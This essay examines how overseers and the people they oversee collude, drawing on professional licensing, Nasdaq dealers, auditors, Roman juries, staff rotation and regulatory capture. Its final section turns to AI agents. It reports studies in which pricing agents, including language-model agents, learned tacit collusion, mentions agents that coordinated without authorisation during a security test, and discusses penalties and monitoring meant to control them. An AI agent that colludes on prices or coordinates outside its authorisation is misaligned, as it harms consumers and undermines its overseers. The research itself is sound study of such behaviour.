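Modern professions use tools similar to those of the guilds. These include licences to practise, codes of conduct and peer review of members' work, and the worst offenders can lose the right to practise. Patients can rarely tell whether a surgeon's mistake was careless or unavoidable, so it makes sense to ask other surgeons, although they may also be the surgeon's competitors.

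In the 1970s, the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership at a clinic in Astoria, Oregon, and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic then helped review his work at the town's only hospital, and a committee recommended ending his right to treat patients there. He resigned before the process finished and sued. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled under antitrust law, and the US Supreme Court upheld his right to sue in 1988. Congress had meanwhile passed a law protecting reviewers who reasonably believed they were improving care; without some protection, doctors might not report a dangerous colleague.

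In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a county bar association's minimum fees, backed by the state bar, were price-fixing. The ruling ended American courts' long-held assumption that antitrust law was meant for trade and hardly applied to the learned professions. Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed someone to check the seller's title, which by law only a lawyer could do. The first lawyer they asked quoted the minimum fee on the county association's list. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. The state bar, which could discipline lawyers, had warned that habitually charging less than the minimum raised a presumption of misconduct.

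Three years later, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court considered a code of ethics that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and that bridges might collapse as a result. The Court held that a defendant may show that a rule helps competition but may not argue that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already settled that question. It therefore did not decide whether the society was right about the dangers of bidding. A society could still protect the public by writing design standards or disciplining members for bad work.

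Antitrust law does not stop a state from restricting competition, and licensing boards claimed the same immunity because state governments create them. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Most of the dentists' complaints that led to the letters were about low prices rather than injuries.

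The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the dental board in 2015. When active members of an occupation control its board, the board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, meaning that an official reviews its decisions and can overrule them. The ruling covers many boards. Rebecca Haw Allensworth (2017) counted about 1,800 in the United States and found that the law required 85% of them to have a majority of current practitioners. States can comply by appointing a reviewer, but a reviewer who knows nothing about dentistry may approve whatever the dentists propose.

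### What licensing does to pay and quality

More than a fifth of American workers now need a licence, up from about one in twenty in the 1950s. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) estimated that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Part of that gap may exist because people who can pass difficult exams would earn more anyway. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) reduced this problem by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by 15% and cuts employment in it by 29%.

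Quality is harder to measure. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) examined the teeth of new US Air Force recruits, who had grown up in states with different rules for dentists. States with stricter rules had higher dental prices, but their recruits' teeth were no healthier. Chiara Farronato and co-authors studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that where licensing was stricter, customers received fewer bids and paid higher prices but were no more satisfied.

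But licensing can save lives when practitioners would otherwise be poorly trained. D. Mark Anderson and co-authors (2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, when many midwives had no training in hygiene, and estimated that deaths of mothers fell by roughly 7%. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, customers are willing to pay more for licensed work, which offsets about 80% of the price increase. Together, these studies support licensing where mistakes are dangerous and customers cannot spot them, but make it hard to defend for most home repairs.

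### Nasdaq's missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, competing dealers on Nasdaq, a computer network, posted the prices at which they would buy and sell shares. A dealer earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991 and compared them with similar shares on other exchanges, where dealers used all the eighths. On Nasdaq, quotes ending in an odd eighth, such as 3/8 or 5/8, were almost entirely missing for 70 of the 100. Without them, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares therefore paid dealers at least $250, when $125 might have been enough.

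Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994, before a journal had published it. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft started using odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple did the same on the next trading day. A change in dealers' costs is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

Even so, many economists doubted that such a large number of dealers could collude. In the basic model, 20 dealers would need a discount factor of at least 0.95 to sustain collusion. But brokers usually sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who promised to match the best price anyone else was quoting, so a dealer who narrowed the spread won few extra orders. If undercutting only doubled a dealer's income for one period, instead of multiplying it by 20, the required discount factor would be 0.5. Paul Godek (1996) thought this way of routing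 orders could explain the wide spreads without collusion.

Recordings of traders' telephone calls made that explanation look incomplete. In July 1996 the Justice Department settled with 24 dealers, who admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to let compliance staff listen to a sample of their traders' calls. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets, reported that dealers who quoted a share with a spread of 75 cents or more by convention used only even eighths. Traders who broke the convention got angry calls from other dealers, some of whom refused to trade with them.

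The report was just as critical of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned Nasdaq and had a legal duty to police it. Dealers had too much influence over its committees, and it had not properly followed up signs that they were coordinating prices. Yet it had energetically disciplined small firms whose customers used an automatic system to trade against dealers who were slow to update their quotes. It thus enforced its rules hardest against those who cost its leading members money. The NASD accepted a censure and promised to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. Dealers paid investors a little over $1 billion to settle lawsuits.

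In 1996 the association moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, as a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman had recommended, and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main boards. It began selling Nasdaq in 2000. In 2007 its regulatory arm merged with that of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which now supervises American brokers and does not run an exchange.

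The first large fall in spreads came two years before the separation, so the separation cannot explain it. Spreads fell by roughly another 30% after January 1997, when the Commission began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own. Publicity and a change in market design therefore did more to narrow spreads than reorganising the regulator. The reorganisation dealt with a separate problem, that dealers could influence whom the association investigated.

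### Auditors who reviewed one another

From the late 1970s, the professional body for American accountants had firms that audited listed companies undergo a review every three years, usually by another accounting firm. Only a few firms were large enough to review the biggest ones, so a firm that gave a competitor a failing review could expect one in return. Critics noted that none of the largest firms had ever failed.

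The reviews did contain some information. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that auditors gained clients after a clean report and lost them after a critical one, which suggests that companies took the reports seriously. But most of the critical reports concerned smaller firms. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, but the review did not cover Andersen's audit of Enron, whose accounts had hidden huge debts. The report was made public a month after Enron went bankrupt.

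Congress ended peer review of these audits in 2002 and gave the work to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. At most two of the board's five members may be accountants. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory levy, so audit firms cannot threaten to withdraw funding. The board's own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year.

These inspectors have been much more critical. They concluded that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. They deliberately choose riskier audits, so these rates do not apply to audits in general. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, and Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to test whether inspections change how auditors behave. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might go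 out of business.

### Separate regulators

England and Wales separated representing lawyers from regulating them without a price-fixing case prompting the change. The Law Society had both represented solicitors and handled complaints about them. In 2007 it handed regulation to what is now the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and Parliament created a board with a non-lawyer majority to oversee the regulators of all legal professions. The Society can still lobby for higher legal fees but no longer decides who loses the right to practise.

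A regulator that is separate from the profession can still perform poorly. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. A review for the oversight board concluded that the solicitors' regulator had not acted adequately on earlier warning signs. Solicitors also still fund the regulator through annual fees, and it depends on them for much of its information. Separation mainly prevents a profession from using discipline to protect its prices, but it does not give the regulator the skill or determination to discipline anyone.

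### Compliance programmes inside firms

Companies also regulate themselves. A typical competition compliance programme forbids staff to discuss prices with competitors, trains the staff most likely to meet them, and provides a hotline for reports. Better programmes also check messages and bids, and punish managers who break the rules. A company can screen its own bids statistically for signs of collusion more accurately than an authority can, because it knows its own costs.

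Such rules can have little effect in practice. From 1946, the American manufacturer General Electric had a written directive against agreeing on prices with competitors, and managers had to sign it. Many of those who signed went on meeting competitors to rig bids for heavy electrical equipment. Some later said they had thought the directive was for show, because their superiors seemed to want the results that collusion brought. In 1961, a judge sent seven executives from General Electric and other firms to jail.

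Authorities disagree about whether a company caught in a cartel deserves credit for its compliance programme. The European Commission gives none, reasoning that the programme evidently failed. Britain's competition authority may take up to 10% off the fine. American judges have been able to reduce a company's culpability score since 1991, but normally not if senior managers took part, as they often do in cartels. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced for all kinds of crime over three decades had received this reduction. Since 2019 the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers have also considered these programmes when deciding whether to bring charges.

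Credit for compliance programmes gives companies a reason to invest in them, but it also lowers F in the stability condition. A cheap programme that earned a 10% discount and prevented nothing would make collusion slightly safer. Authorities therefore have to judge whether a programme is effective even though it failed in the case before them.

There is very little direct evidence that compliance programmes prevent cartels, because researchers cannot observe cartels that never formed. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses and found that those with formal compliance systems reported handling compliance better, although managers' values and resources also mattered. This finding may partly reflect which companies adopt programmes, since those that take the law seriously are more likely both to set one up and to say that it works.

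A compliance programme can only do what the company's owners want. If the expected fine is smaller than the cartel's profit, the owners gain from collusion and have little reason to look for it. A programme is useful to them when the fine is larger, because it helps them control a sales manager who may still gain from colluding if his bonus depends on this year's prices. A compliance officer who reports to the head of sales would have to investigate her own boss, so the Justice Department's guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether compliance staff have enough independence and can go directly to the board.

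## Preventing collusion between overseers and the overseen

A compliance officer who finds that her company is fixing prices can tell the board, or she can keep quiet in exchange for a promotion. The second choice would be supervisor-agent collusion, in which an overseer accepts a favour for hiding what she found. Her employers can try to prevent it by paying more for honest reports, making favours harder to deliver, or having someone else check her work.

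### The price of an honest report

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of collusion between overseers and the overseen in 1986. In it, a principal, such as an environment ministry, relies on a supervisor, such as a pollution inspector, to report on an agent, such as a factory. In an earlier working paper, Tirole shows that a fixed salary would keep the inspector honest if he and the factory could not secretly exchange anything of value, because he would gain nothing by lying. Once secret payments are possible, a fixed salary no longer works.

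Suppose the factory gains 100 if the inspector conceals a violation. It would pay up to 100 for his silence, but it has to disguise the bribe, perhaps as a consulting contract for his brother, and a fifth of the money is lost on the way. The inspector can receive at most 80, so the ministry must pay him at least 80 for reporting the violation. In general, if silence is worth G to the factory and a share k of any bribe reaches the inspector, the reward R has to satisfy

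R ≥ kG.

The ministry can reduce this cost by making bribes harder to pass. If it watched inspectors' families so closely that 60% of every bribe was lost, a reward of 40 would be enough. A smaller G would help too, but G includes the fine that the factory avoids, so raising fines also makes inspectors' silence more valuable to the factory. Tirole argues that organisations therefore use weaker incentives than they would if overseers were incorruptible. A manager who can rate every worker as excellent may do so in return for less trouble from them. If he has to divide a fixed bonus among them, he cannot favour them all, though he can still favour his friends.

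The 20% loss is an assumption. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the loss from other features of the relationship, including how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much he dislikes risk.

The example also assumes that the inspector can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If he can invent it, the reward gives him a way to threaten an honest factory, which would rather pay him than be punished for a violation it did not commit.

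A reward of 80 may also be too low if the factory pays the inspector in advance not to look. Suppose an inspection costs him effort worth 6 and finds evidence 30% of the time. He expects to gain 0.3 × 80 − 6 = 18 from inspecting. The factory would pay up to 30 to avoid the inspection, and 24 of that would reach him, so he accepts. The ministry has to raise the reward to 100 to prevent this. If inspections found evidence 90% of the time, a reward of about 87 would be enough. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly conclude that a principal can ignore advance payments when supervision is likely to produce evidence at low cost.

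Bribes are often favours rather than money, since favours are harder to prove. Tirole gives the example of defence contractors that hire civil servants they have dealt with. The contractor can say it hired the person for her talent. No court would enforce such a bargain, so each side has to trust the other, and trust grows over a long relationship. Tirole therefore recommends rotating supervisors fairly often, or using outsiders such as consultants, even though long relationships have other advantages.

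### Roman juries and accusers

Roman governors had nearly unlimited power over their provinces, and many used it to get rich. In 149 BC Rome set up a permanent court in which provincials could recover what a governor had extorted. But the jurors were senators, like the governors, and they let off colleagues who were notoriously guilty.

A law of 123 or 122 BC, associated with the reformer Gaius Gracchus, replaced senators on juries with knights, wealthy men outside the Senate. Gracchus also wanted the knights to be a political counterweight to the senators. Parts of the law survive on fragments of a bronze tablet, translated in *Acilian Law on the Right to Recovery of Property Officially Extorted* (Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne, 1961). Each year a magistrate chose 450 possible jurors, leaving out senators, most former officials and their fathers, brothers and sons. In each case, the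 defendant first had to name any relatives or fellow club members on the list. The accuser then picked 100 names, excluding his own relatives and fellow club members. The defendant chose the 50 jurors from those 100, so neither side could fill the jury with its friends.

The law also made a juror's vote harder to buy by keeping it secret. Each juror received a wooden ballot with an A for acquittal on one side and a C for condemnation on the other. He rubbed out one letter, covered the other with his fingers, and carried the ballot to the urn with his arm bare so that everyone could see he was casting only one. Jurors also swore to do nothing that would reveal how they or anyone else had voted.

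But the knights had their own interests, because some of them ran the companies that collected taxes in the provinces. In 92 BC a jury of knights convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus of extortion after he had tried to restrain the tax collectors in the province of Asia. Ancient writers treated the verdict as revenge, and Rutilius spent his exile among the people he was convicted of extorting. The dictator Sulla gave the juries back to the senators around 81 BC, and a law of 70 BC divided the seats among senators, knights and a third group.

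Rome had no public prosecutor, so a guilty governor could have a friend accuse him and lose the case on purpose. An acquittal normally ruled out a second trial. When Cicero wanted to prosecute Gaius Verres, a former governor of Sicily, in 70 BC, he first had to defeat a rival accuser who had served under Verres. Cicero argued that this rival was there to protect Verres.

The Roman law on extortion allowed a second trial if the first accuser had colluded. It also offered citizenship to a foreigner who secured a conviction. This worked like the reward in Tirole's model, because a foreign accuser who took a bribe to let the defendant off forfeited the chance of citizenship.

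Roman lawyers called a colluding accuser a *praevaricator*. The Digest, translated in Scott's *The Civil Law*, defines him as someone who takes both sides and betrays his own. If a defendant relied on an earlier acquittal, the court first had to examine that trial for collusion. An accuser convicted of collusion could not bring another accusation, and for some crimes he received the penalty the defendant would have faced. A more serious charge therefore put the accuser at greater risk, but it also let him demand a larger bribe.

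### Votes that nobody can check

Voters can be thought of as overseers of politicians, and a candidate who buys votes is bribing them. For much of the 19th century, British voters announced their choice aloud and Americans used coloured ballots printed by the parties, so a candidate's agent could watch and pay only those who voted as promised. The Australian colonies introduced official ballots marked in private in 1856. Britain followed in 1872, and most American states did so between 1888 and the mid-1890s.

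Suppose a vote is worth 10 to a candidate and costs 5. If his agents can see how people vote, he gains 5 on each vote he buys. With a secret ballot, voters can take the money and vote as they like. If the payment changes only three votes in ten, each payment of 5 brings him an average of 3, and he loses 2.

In Chile, landowners could check how their workers voted until 1958, when an official ballot made this much harder. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) found that right-wing parties, which most landowners supported, then lost more votes in areas where many farm workers depended on a landlord for housing and land.

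Under a secret ballot, a vote buyer can still pay for anything he can observe. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) found that after New York adopted the secret ballot, newspapers in rural parts of the state reported more cases of people being paid to stay at home. A buyer can also have a voter smuggle out a blank ballot. He marks it and gives it to the next voter, who casts it and brings back another blank one. Voters can now simply photograph their marked ballots instead. Secrecy is also a poor safeguard for overseers who have to answer for their decisions. A member of parliament who votes in secret is harder to bribe, but her constituents cannot tell how she voted.

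### Officials far from home

Imperial China tried to keep officials from forming local ties. Under the "rule of avoidance", which began to take shape in the 2nd century, an official could not govern his home area. The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) barred most civil officials from serving in their home province or within 500 *li* (about 280 kilometres) of home. It also kept close relatives from supervising one another and moved magistrates every few years.

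A new magistrate might not understand the local dialect, so he depended on clerks who had lived in the district all their lives. Ch'ü T'ung-tsu's *Local Government in China under the Ch'ing* (1962) describes how these clerks took bribes and controlled the records. The rule against magistrates serving in their home areas had moved much of the opportunity for corruption to people it did not cover. The government limited clerks to five years, but many stayed on under another name. Magistrates paid private secretaries out of their own pockets to watch the clerks.

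Modern India provides some evidence that officials' local ties matter. It assigns senior civil servants to states by a formula, which places some in their home state and others elsewhere. Guo Xu, Marianne Bertrand and Robin Burgess found that people who knew the officials' work rated those serving in their home state as more corrupt and less able to resist political pressure. These ratings reflect opinions of the officials rather than measured bribes.

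### Testing rotation in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea with students in Bonn and reported the results in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and in a 2004 journal article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer up to 9 talers, an invented currency, to a student playing an official. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and the official received three times any amount she accepted. She then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and one that paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both would lose all their earnings.

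With a bribe of 6, the dishonest decision left the firm and the official with 48 each instead of 36, but the others lost 48 between them. The official would earn 6 more by taking the bribe and deciding honestly. In a single round, a selfish official would therefore cheat the firm, so the firm would not offer a bribe. But an official who expected more bribes from the same firm had a reason to make the dishonest decision it had paid for.

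| | Same partner throughout | New random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions that harmed the others | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms offered less when partners changed, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. But one decision in seven still harmed the others, so some students playing officials returned a favour to someone they could not identify.

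Later experiments found similar effects on officials but mixed effects on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

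Staff rotation in practice is much weaker than in Abbink's experiment, where partners changed after every decision. An official who stays for three years may deal with the same firm dozens of times. Firms can also ask her predecessor how she behaves, which the students in the experiment could not do because they sat in separate cubicles. The experiment is good evidence that repeated contact sustains bribery, but a government cannot use it to decide how often to move its staff or whether the benefit is worth the cost of training them.

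The anti-corruption research centre U4 cites estimates that corruption costs some developing countries 30% or more of their customs revenue. Customs services often move officers between offices at regular intervals, but whoever assigns the posts can sell the best ones. Robert Wade (1982) described such a market in an irrigation department in southern India. Engineers paid for transfers to lucrative posts and recovered the money from farmers and contractors. They had to recover it quickly because they held each post only briefly.

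### Two signatures

Separation of duties divides a transaction so that no one can complete it alone. In a town hall, for example, one employee orders asphalt, another confirms that it arrived and a third pays the bill. Dual approval, also called the four-eyes principle, requires two people to approve the same decision.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because it let Nick Leeson, who traded for it in Singapore, also run the office that recorded and settled his trades. He hid his losses in an unused account until they reached £827 million. In 1994, the bank's own auditors had recommended splitting his two jobs. If a separate office had settled his trades, he would have had to deceive its staff or persuade them to help.

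A second approver makes bribery more expensive. If an inspector demands 60 for the risk of approving a false report, a factory that gains 100 from the report can afford to bribe him. Bribing two inspectors would cost 120, which is more than the factory gains. A second approver also offers some protection when the factory cannot tell in advance who is corrupt. If one inspector in five takes bribes, the chance that two inspectors chosen independently both do so is one in 25.

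In practice, the two people who must sign are rarely independent. A deputy who signs whatever his boss has signed adds no check. People who approve payments together for years can also form the kind of relationship that the second signature was supposed to prevent. Jan Schikora (2011) tested dual approval in a laboratory bribery game and found that it increased corruption. Pairs of officials who discussed the decision tended to choose what earned them the most. If a citizen needs both signatures for a permit she is entitled to, each official can also demand a separate bribe.

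### Auditors in Gujarat

Many countries let companies choose and pay the auditors who check them, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state had been required to hire a certified auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

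The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a few weeks.
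- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported emissions below the legal limit, often just below it. The changes reduced false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

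The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, and repeat measurements would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find customers. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The package also cost more than the usual system, because auditors received nearly twice the usual fee and the repeat measurements added a further expense.

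### Audits of roads and mayors

Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, the government audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them in advance that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken used these estimates, local prices and interviews about wages to calculate what the roads had cost, then compared that with what the villages claimed to have spent. In villages without a guaranteed audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this to about 19%. But officials in audited villages also hired more of their relatives, which does not show up as missing spending.

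Olken also tried asking villagers to supervise the work. Inviting them to public meetings reduced theft of wages, which workers notice, but had little effect on theft of materials, since few people can tell how much gravel is in a road. Total theft therefore barely changed.

Even when an audit was certain to happen, a fifth of the money still went missing, partly because auditors mostly found faulty paperwork rather than evidence that would support a prosecution. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% therefore raises the chance of punishment by much less.

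In 2003, Brazil began selecting municipalities for federal audits by public lottery, which keeps officials from paying to stay off the list. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. They found that earlier audits had reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a police raid or conviction, 20% more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal consequences rather than fear of losing an election.

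The two percentages measure different things. Olken promised an audit before the money was spent, while Brazilian mayors were reacting to a past audit and a small chance of another. The auditors in both studies came from the national government and had fewer local ties than village or municipal auditors would have had. Neither study shows what would happen if audits became so routine that local officials got to know their auditors.

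### Changing auditors and delaying new jobs

Company auditors present the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat, since they are usually paid by the companies they audit. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost it both. American law now bans auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must change every five years, but the firm can stay. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator unsuccessfully asked Congress to make companies change audit firms.

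Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow longer periods in some cases. This limits how long an auditor and a company can stay close, but the company still chooses its next auditor, so firms that want the work still have a reason to be known as lenient. In Gujarat, a three-year limit had not prevented false reports. South Korea went further in 2018 with a law that lets many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, then requires them to accept one chosen by the regulator for three.

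A new audit firm also knows less about the business. Mara Cameran and her co-authors (2015) studied Italy, which had required rotation for decades, and found that audits were worse in the first three years after a change than later on.

Cooling-off periods stop overseers from being rewarded with a job, as some Japanese officials who aided bidding rings were. Darleen Druyun, who bought aircraft for the US Air Force, discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating a lease of more than $20 billion for its refuelling planes. Boeing had already hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her request. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison in 2004.

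American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year. It also permanently bars officials from representing anyone else in matters they handled personally. In Tirole's model, a delay reduces k, because a job that starts two years later is worth less today and the company may forget its promise.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a future job makes overseers more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents, and lower-quality ones, to law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and his co-authors (2015) found that government lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher on financial fraud, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. A long ban on taking such jobs would stop the favours but might also discourage talented people from joining the government.

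### Regulatory capture

A regulator can favour an industry even if nobody takes a bribe. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit and shape it to keep out competitors. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people use the term "capture" too freely. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit everyone else, or may be a mistake. They want anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Abolishing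 the regulator may make sense only when capture is strong.

Regulators may also adopt an industry's views because they admire its experts or share their background and social circles, as James Kwak describes in the same book. Staff rotation, which Idowu and colleagues list as a remedy for such "cognitive capture", can help when one examiner has grown too close to one bank, but it helps less when all examiners have studied the same economics or rely on the banks for information. Carpenter and Moss's book also discusses consumer advocates whom the state pays to argue against the industry, so that regulators hear another side.

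Alternating supervisors can reveal leniency without establishing whether collusion caused it. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors. The state supervisors seemed to worry more about harming the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

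### Lost judgement and overseers who can be bought

Rules that take decisions away from overseers also stop them from using what they know. Tirole expects organisations that fear collusion to rely on impersonal rules and become bureaucracies, in which officials apply a rule even when they can see that it does not suit the case.

Duflo and her co-authors measured this drawback in a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018. They doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's inspectors knew which plants were likely to be the worst polluters and visited them far more often. The researchers estimated that inspections officials chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random selection therefore wastes inspections when officials use their judgement honestly, and is most useful when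 they would otherwise sell exemptions.

Adding another overseer can just change who gets bribed. Tirole points out that creating a special unit to police the police leaves the question of who will watch that unit. The principal can limit the problem by giving the second overseer a small, easily checked task, as in Gujarat, where engineers only had to repeat a measurement. An overseer with wide powers to review every decision would be much more valuable to bribe.

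At Madagascar's main port, a computer was supposed to prevent collusion by assigning import declarations to customs inspectors at random, but the assignments were manipulated. Cyril Chalendar, Ana Fernandes, Gaël Raballand and Bob Rijkers (2023) compared the actual assignments with what chance would produce, much as statistical screens compare bids with competitive behaviour. They found that some inspectors handled the same brokers' declarations far more often than chance would explain. These declarations were more likely to involve tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The customs service then had an outside company assign inspectors. This stopped the original manipulation for a time, but the people involved found another way to get declarations to the inspectors they wanted.

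## Applying the five categories to AI agents

Lawmakers and auctioneers designed the measures described so far for people, or for companies run by people. By 2018 Joseph Harrington was considering how competition law should treat software that colludes by itself. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors made the question more concrete by publishing a simulation in which separate programs set the prices of competing products using Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of recent prices. It usually picks the price with the best record and sometimes tries another. Nobody told the programs to collude and they had no way to communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

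Q-learning programs need long training for each market, while language models, which learn from text and follow written instructions, can start setting prices at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used GPT-4 to run pricing agents, programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal, in this case long-run profit. Pairs of these agents charged more than the competitive price within 300 periods. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability, and in 29% when they included a statement that lower prices sell more.

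AI agents have also coordinated outside simulated markets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had worked together without authorisation during a security test.

### What the human devices presuppose

Idowu and colleagues propose mechanisms for AI agents that correspond to the human ones in each of their five categories. They describe the mapping as conceptual and did not test it. Most of the human mechanisms rely on assumptions about the colluders that may not hold for AI agents.

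| Category | Human device | Proposed counterpart | What the human device presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, debarment | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion from a platform | A lasting identity and fear of loss |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity, bounties | Immunity for the first agent to report; agents rewarded for reporting others | Awareness of wrongdoing and separate interests |
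| Monitoring and auditing | Screens, inspections | Complete activity logs, overseer agents, random audits | A known standard of competitive behaviour |
| Market design | Sealed bids, new competitors | Limited communication, delayed feedback, a mix of models | Separate interests |
| Governance | Independent regulators, staff rotation | Separate teams for development and oversight, regular replacement of agents, emergency shutdown | Overseers with interests of their own |

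### Penalties

A fine on an AI agent is a deduction from the score it is programmed or instructed to maximise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) simulated two platforms that charge both buyers and sellers and set prices by Q-learning. The platforms colluded more when users gained more from one another's presence, as they do on social media. To reduce collusion, the researchers proposed adding a penalty to the learning rule when a platform's price exceeds the market average. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

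If both platforms charge the same high price, neither is above the average. The penalty therefore probably works by making it costly to raise a price first, or to keep it high after the other platform cuts. The platforms' owners are also unlikely to install a penalty that reduces their own profits unless a regulator forces them.

Garra tested a penalty that does not change the agents' programming. The simulation subtracts expected damages, which grow with the size and duration of the overcharge, from each firm's profit. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents with the profit-focused instructions averaged 0.57 without regulation. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24, and the damages reduced it to 0.08. The agents saw only that their profits had fallen, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed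 a regulator. A penalty can therefore work without anything like fear, provided the agent sees the loss and adjusts to it. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only seven runs per condition.

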